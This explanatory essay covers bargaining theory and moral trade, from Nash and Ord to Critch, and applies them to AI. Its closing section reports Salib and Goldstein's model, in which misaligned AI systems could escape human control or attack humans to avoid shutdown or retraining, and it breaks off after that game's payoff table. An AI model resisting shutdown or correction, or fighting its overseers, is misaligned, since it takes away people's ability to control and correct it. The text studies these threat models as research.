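# How agents with different values cooperate through trade and shared rules, and when they fight over control

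## What it means for agents to disagree and still gain from a deal

Agents that want different things can trade, obey common rules, hand a decision to some joint procedure, or fight over who decides. An agent is anything that chooses among actions as if it were pursuing goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Economists, game theorists and political scientists developed most of the theory for people, firms and states, and computer scientists have since applied it to machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It lists several things that help, including understanding of the other side, communication, commitments that hold, and institutions such as norms and legal systems.

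### Preferences and how they diverge

An agent's preferences are its ranking of possible outcomes. They need not be selfish. As Ord points out in *Moral Trade* (2015), economists put a person's moral views and tastes into a single ranking. An agent also doesn't need a mind to have preferences in this sense. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies the definition to AI systems based on what they reliably do, and makes no claim about their inner states.

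Two agents have divergent values when they rank some or all outcomes differently. This can happen in three ways, and the source of any gain from a deal is different in each.

Agents who disagree may care about different things. In one of Ord's examples, Victoria worries mostly about the suffering of farm animals, while Paul worries about global poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Each cares less about the other's cause but does not oppose it, so a concession that matters little to Paul can matter a great deal to Victoria, and vice versa.

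Two agents may want opposite things on one issue and still gain from a deal. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns over a gun control bill. Their donations would cancel out, so both would rather see the money go to a charity they both like. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges like this, which differences in moral views make possible.

Each agent may also want the same resources for itself. Mary and Susan, again in Ord's paper, both believe that a person should put her own family first. This shared principle sets them at odds because they have different families. Two firms that want the same plot of land are in the same position. If they care only about the plot, what one gains the other loses, and an agreement can only spare them the losses from fighting over it. Those losses can be very large, which is why scholars of war treat war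 as a failure of bargaining.

Most real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. In a border dispute, two governments may both want the same farmland, hold opposite views about a shrine, and care to different degrees about fishing rights.

### Pareto improvements and the disagreement point

A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one party prefers and none considers worse. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change is possible. This is a weak test because it rules out waste but doesn't settle how much each party should get. If two people both want all of a cake, giving all of it to one of them is Pareto optimal, because any other division would leave her with less.

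The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, limits how they can share the gains. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the open question is the tariff it may charge on European imports in the meantime. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. Kıbrıs points out that a deal needs everyone's consent, while either side can bring about disagreement alone by refusing. So neither will accept less than its disagreement payoff, and the gains from trade are whatever the deal gives the parties above that level.

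Usually many deals meet this condition. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed which one two rational bargainers should expect, and most later work starts from its answer. Nash measured preferences by utility, a scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has a utility of 5. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so one person's utility of 10 cannot be compared with another's.

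The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Writing u for each party's utility from the deal and d for its utility at the disagreement point, it maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units to divide. If they fail to agree, Ana gets 20 and Ben gets nothing. Both have linear utility, meaning each unit is worth as much to them as the one before. If Ana takes x and Ben takes the rest, the product of their gains over disagreement is (x − 20)(100 − x). An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and giving Ana 70 gives 50 × 30, which is also 1,500. The product is largest when Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40, which leaves each of them 40 better off than without a deal and gives 40 × 40 = 1,600. With linear utility, the solution is always for each party to take its disagreement payoff and split the remainder equally.

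The split therefore changes when the disagreement point changes. If Ana finds a better alternative, worth 40, the remaining surplus shrinks to 60 and she gets 70. She can also get 70 without improving her own alternative, by making Ben 20 units worse off if they fail to agree. His disagreement payoff drops to −20, the surplus grows to 100, and she gets half of that plus her original 20. Nash's 1950 paper ruled out this second route by assuming that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats.

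Threats matter a lot when one party is much stronger. Suppose Ben was living comfortably on 45 units before Ana arrived, and would now lose all of them if talks broke down. The original deal gives him 40. He is right to accept it because he would otherwise have nothing, but he is still worse off than if he had never met Ana. Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets if talks fail, from the no-interaction baseline, which is what it would have without the other party. Bargaining guarantees a party at least its disagreement payoff, but not its baseline.

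Why the product of the gains, and not their sum? Nash set down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only this rule meets all of them. In Kıbrıs's statement there are four:

- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the scale on which either party's utility is measured makes no difference.
- If some deals that the parties would have rejected turn out to be unavailable, their choice stays the same.

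The proof rescales both utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the (1, 1) deal, would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line on which the utilities sum to 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions pick out (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing the extra deals doesn't change the answer. Economists have argued most about the fourth condition, and some rival rules drop it.

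Equal gains in money are a special case. In Nash's example, two men barter small goods without money. One gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 on his scale and the other man gains 5 on his. The product of these gains is 60, which is higher than for any other swap. Attitudes to risk also matter, because the party more afraid of ending up with nothing gets less. In Kıbrıs's tariff case, two parties who are indifferent to risk and care equally about the rate settle halfway, at a rate of one half. If the candidate country is instead averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the rate, the solution falls to one third.

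### Why a good deal can still fail

Nash's solution takes for granted that the parties will carry out what they agree. Often each would do better by taking the other's side of the bargain and withholding its own. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that plain exchange has the same structure. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to give a cap away or keep it. If a person's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other cap is worth 2, the payoffs are these:

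| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | Rose 2, Bill 2 | Rose 0, Bill 3 |
| **Rose keeps** | Rose 3, Bill 0 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

If Bill gives, Rose gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Bill keeps, she gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for her either way, and the same is true for Bill. So both keep and get 1 each, although an exchange would have given them 2 each. Neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Knowing that a better outcome exists doesn't change what either of them will choose. A court that would make Rose pay for breaking her promise to give can help, because it lowers the 3 she gets by cheating.

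Repetition can partly replace a court in enforcing a deal. Suppose Rose and Bill face this choice repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability p, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, that they will meet again. Each gives as long as the other has always given, and keeps forever after a betrayal. If Rose cheats now, she gains 1 in this round (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so she does at least as well by giving if that number is at least 1, which means p must be at least one half.

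In theory, the argument fails if both agents know which round is the last. They will cheat in that round because they have nothing left to lose. That gives them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People seldom reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

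In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 entrants, all of whom had seen the results of the first. But Tit for Tat isn't the best strategy in every setting, because a strategy's success depends on which others are present. Permanent mutual cheating is also still an equilibrium of the repeated game. The folk theorem shows that when the future matters enough, there are equilibria with mutual cooperation in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Cooperation also depends on each party expecting the other to be around, and worth dealing with, in later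 rounds.

### Trade between unequal producers

A party who is better at everything can still gain from trade. According to the theory of comparative advantage, this is because the gains depend on opportunity cost, the value of whatever a producer gives up to make something.

Suppose a fast producer can make either 100 mathematical proofs or 50 meals in an hour, and a slow one can make either 1 proof or 2 meals. The fast producer is better at both, but it gives up 2 proofs for each meal it makes, while the slow producer gives up only half a proof. If they trade at one proof per meal, both gain. The slow producer spends an hour cooking 2 meals and swaps them for 2 proofs, twice what it could have made alone. The fast producer gives 2 proofs for meals that it would have had to give up 4 proofs to make itself.

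The economist David Ricardo made the argument about countries. In his example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make its cloth and would need 120 to make its wine, so it does better to make cloth and buy wine from Portugal. Portugal could make either good with fewer men, but it still gains by trading wine for cloth. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an everyday example. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it.

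The gains can be lopsided, though. In the example of proofs and meals, the fast producer comes out 2 proofs ahead, or a little over a minute of its time, for each hour the slow producer works. If finding, paying or supervising its partner takes more than that, the fast producer is better off working alone. Any rate between half a proof and 2 proofs per meal leaves both better off, and choosing a rate in that range is a bargaining problem of the kind Nash studied. If both count their gains in proofs, his solution is 1.25 proofs per meal. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* says more generally that the theory shows both sides gaining from trade but doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

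Applying the theory of comparative advantage to AI depends heavily on assumptions about what is scarce and whether each party can choose to be left alone. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. If it is short of chips, it may pay humans to do work that would otherwise take up those chips. If it is short of energy, humans lose their advantage, because they also need energy to live. *Comparative Advantage and AI* stresses that the theorem compares trading with going separate ways. It doesn't rule out that one party would do better still by killing the other and taking its goods.

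### Four positions

People who accept all of this theory still disagree about how far it goes, and their views fall into roughly four positions.

- **Trade is enough.** Parties whose values conflict can usually find some exchange that each of them prefers, as Ord argues for people with different moral views, so the main task is to make such exchanges easier.
- **Contract and property rights make trade safe.** Salib and Goldstein argue that current law leaves humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, and that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue would make peaceful trade more profitable than attack.
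- **Shared rules matter more than shared values.** The economist Robin Hanson, in Mohseni's summary, holds that what counts most is a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own.
- **None of these replaces alignment or leverage.** Mohseni argues that once humans can neither withhold something an AI system needs nor impose a serious cost on it, they stay as well off as before only if its goals sufficiently match their own.

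One dispute is over whether agents will keep their deals, especially when one party expects to grow stronger and could later break them. Even parties who would keep a deal may be unable to agree on one, since each can hold out for the version that suits it best. Another dispute is over whether trade makes fighting over resources less likely. There is also the question of who may overrule whom when the parties can't agree and somebody has to act. Much also depends on how AI agents actually behave when they have something to trade or a rule to keep, because most of the theory describes idealised bargainers.

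## The case for trade between opposed values

Those who think trade is enough compare compromise with competing for control. When two parties with opposed values compete, each has some chance of getting everything and some chance of getting nothing. A compromise is worth making if both prefer it to that gamble, and neither has to adopt the other's view. Tomasik (2013) makes this argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, using an example of two sides with sharply opposed values.

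Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most wildlife habitats. Tomasik imagines the two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (a machine with broadly human abilities), which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. Each side has an even chance of winning, so if victory is worth 100 to each and defeat is worth 0, each has an expected payoff of 50.

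But the ecologists care more about species diversity than the number of organisms, and more about large animals than termites and cockroaches. So the welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Some ecologists might even accept lifelike robots or simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik supposes the ecologists would find the whole package about 60% as good as victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

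Tomasik made up the numbers, but they come out above 50 for a general reason. On a graph with one side's payoff on each axis, the gamble lies on the straight line between the two total victories. The possible deals lie on a curve that bulges out beyond this line whenever each side can first give up what it values least. In Tomasik's example curve, the ecologists get 100 − W²/100 when the welfarists get W, so if the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can get 64.

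Both sides can also gain from compromise when one is stronger. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting has an expected value of 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. On the same curve, the Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. Tomasik accepts that such compromises reflect power rather than fairness, and uses the phrase "might makes right". He also thinks a small movement with good prospects shouldn't settle too early, much as the founders of a young company may turn down a first offer.

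### Where the gains come from, and when they vanish

Parties can gain from trade when they differ in how strongly they care about particular things. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to fill space with happy simulated minds and another that wants to fill it with paperclips. The first needs stars for energy, and the second needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel. Each would benefit from trading away some of what it needs less. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, by the Oxford political scientist Pelc, describes a real trade from 1987, when the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. Bolivia may well have valued the forest too, but it had more urgent uses for money. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 such swaps.

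Diminishing returns are another reason to trade. An egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself can get almost everything she wants from a tiny share of the universe's resources, so she values a guaranteed tiny share far more than a small chance of getting the whole. On the utility scale that Nash used, having diminishing returns is the same as being averse to risk.

A deal can benefit both sides even if only one of them is averse to risk. Suppose two parties could fight over 100 units, with each equally likely to win them all. The cautious party's utility is the square root of the number of units she gets, so the fight gives her an even chance of 10 or 0. Her expected utility is 5, the same as she would get from 25 units for certain. The other party values each unit equally, so the fight is worth 50 units to him. If they instead agree that she takes 36 units and he takes 64, her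 utility rises from 5 to 6 and his from 50 to 64. Insurance works on the same principle, since an insurer can take on risks that its customers would pay to avoid.

Trade can't benefit both parties if their values are exactly opposed, because any outcome that is better for one is equally worse for the other. There is also nothing to gain if both sides want the same resource for incompatible uses, each additional unit is worth as much to them as the last, and fighting itself would destroy nothing that either side values. In Tomasik's example, one agent wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the first is twice as likely to win a fight. The paperclip maker values a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of getting all of them, and the staple maker is likewise indifferent between a guaranteed third and a one-third chance of getting everything.

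But small changes to that case make compromise better for both sides. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, a peaceful two-to-one split gives each side more than it could expect from fighting. A small overlap in what they want has a similar effect. Tomasik supposes that someone invents a staple with room for paperclips inside it. The staple maker can then offer to include some paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources, and both sides do better.

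Compromise is harder with an agent that has increasing returns. Suppose it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. A half chance of getting all the matter, M, is then worth M²/2 to it, while half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so it would rather gamble than share. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Even they could avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots, if both sides would accept the result.

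### Trades between people with different moral views

Ord's examples of moral trade apply the same reasoning to ordinary life. Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if Paul, who already gives 10% of his, stops eating meat. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year each asks how the other is keeping it up. Through a small sacrifice, Paul sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and wouldn't give 1% of her income for that cause alone, but the trade lets her roughly double her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

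The two colleagues who plan to fund opposite sides of a gun control bill can send money to a shared cause instead, even if their planned donations differ in size. If one had planned to give $10,000 and the other $1,000, each could redirect $1,000, and the first would still give the remaining $9,000 to their own side. They also don't have to agree about whose campaign works better. Suppose each believes that their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other side's. Each would then value giving $1,000 to each campaign the same as a net $500 for their own. If the trade would send the combined $2,000 to the aid charity Oxfam, each should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

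Ord calls a moral trade pure if both parties think its result is morally better, as the two colleagues do. Other moral trades are mixed. For example, if Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat, she would gain morally and the stranger would gain financially.

Ord shows which deals are possible by drawing each option as a point on a graph. A point's height shows how good the option is on one party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how good it is on the other's. One point is the default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal, known in bargaining theory as the disagreement point. Only options above and to the right of the default can attract both parties. Four options in Ord's graph are Pareto optimal, but two of them each leave one party worse off than the default, so a voluntary deal can reach only the other two.

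A deal may be possible even when no single option is better for both parties than the default. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve much more by working together, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's project. Say that working alone is worth 4 to each, joint work on one's own project is worth 10, and joint work on the other's is worth 3. Either joint project would leave one person worse off than working alone, but a coin toss between the two is worth 6.5 to each on average. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns instead. Or the person whose project they choose can redirect some of her charitable giving to a cause that the other prefers.

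### Trust, third parties and bad incentives

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust, of which he distinguishes two kinds. The first, factual trust, is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal. It is harder to establish in moral trade than when buying groceries, because Paul eats most of his meals out of Victoria's sight and the arrangement has no end date. Checking receipts once a year helps, since it turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one. Each party could also deposit money with a third party and lose it if they cheat.

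Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know whether he would have given it up. Contract law can't help with this, and a longer deal makes it worse, because nobody can say what Paul would otherwise be eating in ten years. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other well.

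Even when a deal doesn't require shared values, a partner's values can affect whether they can be trusted. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, a person should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation wouldn't suffer. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner.

A moral trade is also guaranteed to be an improvement only by the values of the people who make it, and others may think it makes the world worse. Ord thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, because many trades would also please outsiders. He doesn't measure this, and the argument depends on who is able to trade.

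The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might take it up in the hope that others will pay him to stop, which comes close to extortion. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. This limits the damage, but he concedes that such incentives could cancel a significant part of the gains from trade in some areas.

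Organised moral trade has a short history. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader in return. Gore gained a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader got one towards the 5% national share that would bring him federal funding. Thousands of people used the sites, and a federal appeals court later upheld the practice.

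Repledge, a similar scheme for donations, never carried out a trade. Before the 2012 election, it planned to pair equal amounts given to the two main parties and send that money to charity instead. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether this was allowed, and presumes that legal doubts ended the project. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved it, but the founder couldn't raise the roughly $2 million he needed.

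### Would people accept such deals?

Pelc tested the demand for moral trade in two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans in 2024. The first had 2,244 participants, selected to fill quotas for party, sex and age. Each participant imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing one. The causes were Democratic and Republican for some participants, and pro-choice and pro-life organisations for others. In the scenario, a mutual friend suggested that both give their money to a charity instead. Participants had already chosen this charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organisation. Pelc offered these options because he had found that views on health, animal welfare and conservation had the least to do with party.

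Large majorities accepted the deal, 86.2% for party donations and 73% for reproductive rights. Pelc then tried to make it less attractive. He ran the second experiment from November 1 to 4, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans. He also changed the shared cause to the upkeep of public parks, which he expected few people to feel strongly about. About 83% still accepted.

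People with strong views were less willing, though most still agreed. In the second experiment, 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderate ones. Describing the other person as a moderate or as a strongly committed opponent made almost no difference. Pelc had expected people to prefer a committed opponent as a partner, since persuading that person not to donate achieves more. One explanation he offers is that dislike of committed opponents cancelled out this advantage.

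Pelc's formal model suggests another reason for strong partisans to hesitate. Suppose each person has $100 to give and values a dollar to their own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to the parks at α. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each gets 0. If both give to the parks instead, each gets 200α. If one cheats while the other keeps the deal, the cheater gets 100γ + 100α and the victim gets 100α − 100γ. With γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the deal is worth 100 to each person, cheating is worth 250, and being cheated is worth −150. In this model, stronger partisanship doesn't change the value of an honest deal, but it raises both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated.

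This fits the answers people gave when Pelc asked for their main reservation. In the first experiment, a quarter of participants picked distrust of Taylor. About 16% thought people shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs, and 8% felt they would be betraying their own beliefs. The largest group, 38%, chose none of the listed reasons.

Before asking the question, Pelc gave some participants a short description of vote trading in Congress, where members agree to support each other's bills. These participants were significantly less willing to trade than those who had read a neutral description of how a bill becomes law, although Pelc had expected the comparison to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge acts mainly by principle, and absent among those who judge mainly by results. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of their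 unease about bargaining over beliefs, or that they disapprove of such deals in Congress. Tomasik points to related research which found that an offer of money can make people less willing to compromise on a value they hold sacred, but that they are more open to compromise when the other side concedes something it holds sacred. How a mediator presents a moral trade may therefore matter as much as its terms.

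The surveys show that most people don't reject the idea on principle, but not how many would go through with it, because the money was imaginary and nobody had to rely on a real opponent. The evidence that trading makes opponents more tolerant is weaker still. In the early draft, people just told that their opponent had accepted the deal were slightly more tolerant of the other party, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc nevertheless suggests that trading may itself reduce polarisation. He presented the retitled paper at an Oxford workshop in February 2026, according to Nuffield College's *Moral Trade Under Polarization* (2026).

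Pelc also sees a limit that better mechanisms can't remove. A vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can easily strike a bargain because neither has strong feelings about the other's cause. When people's views on every subject line up with their party, it is harder to find causes the other side is neutral about. And however well trade works, each side would still prefer that the other agreed with it. Pelc regards moral trade as a way to live with division and thinks reducing the division would be better.

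### Merging into a single agent

In all these deals the parties remain separate, so each has to rely on the other. They could instead build one agent to act for both, or even merge into one. Writers on the forum LessWrong use the term "values handshake" for a proposed trade of this kind between superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human), in which each gives up its own objective for one that combines the two.

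The forum's entry takes its example from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A war would use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be too weak afterwards to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy everything out of spite or as a strategy. If both can predict who would win, they also have little reason to fight to find out.

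What should the merged agent want? The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer. If the parties have the same beliefs about what each course of action will lead to, any Pareto-optimal plan is one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

with weights that stay fixed. The reason is geometric. If the agent can choose between plans at random, any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable, so the set of achievable results has no dents in its outer edge. At every Pareto-optimal point on that edge, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the weights.

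The weights are different from the parties' chances of winning a fight. In Tomasik's example with odds of 80 to 20, the Nash deal gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. This deal maximises 0.6 times the ecologists' utility plus 0.4 times the welfarists'. At that point on the curve, giving the welfarists another 3 units would take 2 from the ecologists, so the weighted sum would stay the same. Harsanyi's formula describes the form of an efficient agreement, but the parties still have to bargain over the weights.

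If two parties merge into a single agent, neither is left with goods it could refuse to hand over. But each must still be sure that the new agent has the agreed objective and will keep it. Tomasik doubts that anyone could easily guarantee this for a complex system that keeps learning for billions of years.

### When the parties also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's formula fails when the parties have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows this with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it in half between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

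If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a share worth 20 to them. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of getting the cake, and that chance is worth 27 to her. Bob is equally confident that he will get it, so the bet is worth 27 to him too. Both therefore prefer the bet to splitting the cake.

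No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so even if it uses the colour to decide, Alice gets 20 at best. At exactly two thirds, Bob gets 20 at best for the same reason.

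Critch proved what an efficient agent must do instead. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. E₁ and E₂ are the utilities each party would expect from the action under its own beliefs. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities each party's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the agent's actions. A party whose beliefs predicted the observations better gets more weight from then on.

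In the cake example, suppose that Alice and Bob both start with a weight of one half. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Alice's share of the weight is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their opposite predictions, her share of the weight would have risen to 60% and the robot would have split the cake. Both would have preferred to split it, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

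The proof treats the two parties' outlooks as two possible worlds. An imaginary hidden coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂, decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the one that counts, or works as Bob believes and his is. An agent that does as well as possible under this uncertainty is also Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob. As the agent learns, it updates its estimate of how the coin fell, which shifts the weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, observations don't change the estimate, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

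Small disagreements can add up to large transfers of control. Suppose that Alice assigns a probability of 60% to each of ten observations, Bob assigns 40%, and all ten occur. Her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, or nearly 58 in total. Bob could enter as an equal partner and end up with almost no say. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hope that such contracts would make agreement easier, provided that the parties remain willing to honour the contract after its implicit bets have been settled.

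These gains also differ from those in Tomasik's and Ord's examples, where both parties can be right about what they are getting. Alice and Bob can't both be right, because whatever the true probability of red, at least one of them has an expected payoff of 15 or less from betting on the cake, when sharing it would have given 20. The result therefore shows what the parties would agree to given their beliefs, but not that the deal will be good for both. Tomasik expects very rational agents to treat each other's opinions as evidence and largely stop disagreeing about facts, which would leave them little to bet on.

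Critch's theorem assumes that this process has already finished, so each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might do better to trade for that information, perhaps by giving up some weight. Critch also notes that Pareto optimality alone doesn't ensure that both parties prefer the shared agent to having none, and that the parties may misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they would do alone, to get better terms. His aim is practical, because if two countries could agree on how a powerful AI system would serve them both, they would have less reason to race to build separate ones.

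### Trade and partial moral agreement

The most ambitious case for trade concerns the whole future. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, which would be one way to reach such a future. They think the most likely route is for some people to come close to the correct view and, under the right conditions, to trade or compromise with people who hold other views.

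They rely heavily on trade because they doubt that people will reach full agreement. People with very different moral views agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but largely because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both support a hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which few preferences remain, and the second would see little value in it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could end up far apart after much more of it. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors of logic, but people who start from different values and reflect in different ways could still reach different conclusions.

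Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. People whose values come from modern society will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Some moral agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Tomasik's reasoning suggests why partial agreement might be enough. People who mainly want long and comfortable lives for themselves would soon have all they needed, and could give up distant resources, with little loss to themselves, to people who care how those resources are used. The arguments in the essay have made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%.

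But trade can only serve values that somebody holds and has the power to bargain for. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a mostly great future is unlikely if nobody is aiming at one. They also point out that much past progress came from mistreated groups who protested and organised on their own behalf. Chickens can't do that, and people might design digital minds that never complain. In a compromise weighted by power, the interests of such beings count only as far as someone with bargaining power is willing to give something up for them, as Victoria does for farm animals.

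## The case for letting AI systems own property and make contracts

Trade requires parties that can own things and rely on promises, and under current law AI systems can do neither. They belong to the companies that make them, which may alter or delete them at will, and an AI system can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes violent conflict between humans and AI systems more likely. They would give sufficiently capable AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

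### Which AI systems the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are misaligned, strategic, and moderately powerful. Misaligned systems pursue goals that conflict at least partly with what people want. Strategic systems can predict how people will respond and plan around it. Moderately powerful systems have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but risk heavy losses if they try.

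People can switch off a weaker system. A much stronger one could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, so it would have no reason to bargain. The range in between is wide. It could include systems that outperform people at every task, provided that those systems would still lose a lot in a war or that people still had something worth buying. In early 2026, Salib and Goldstein classed existing systems as weak, though their example was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

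The proposal offers little protection from an AI system whose goals are exactly opposed to ours. In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Salib said that an AI system that valued human suffering would be a real worry.

### Why conflict is the default

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI systems each act as a single player with two choices. They can attack, which means trying to disable the other side for good, or they can ignore it and pursue their own goals. Humans attack an AI system by shutting it down, retraining it or taking complete control of what it does. The payoffs are these:

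| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

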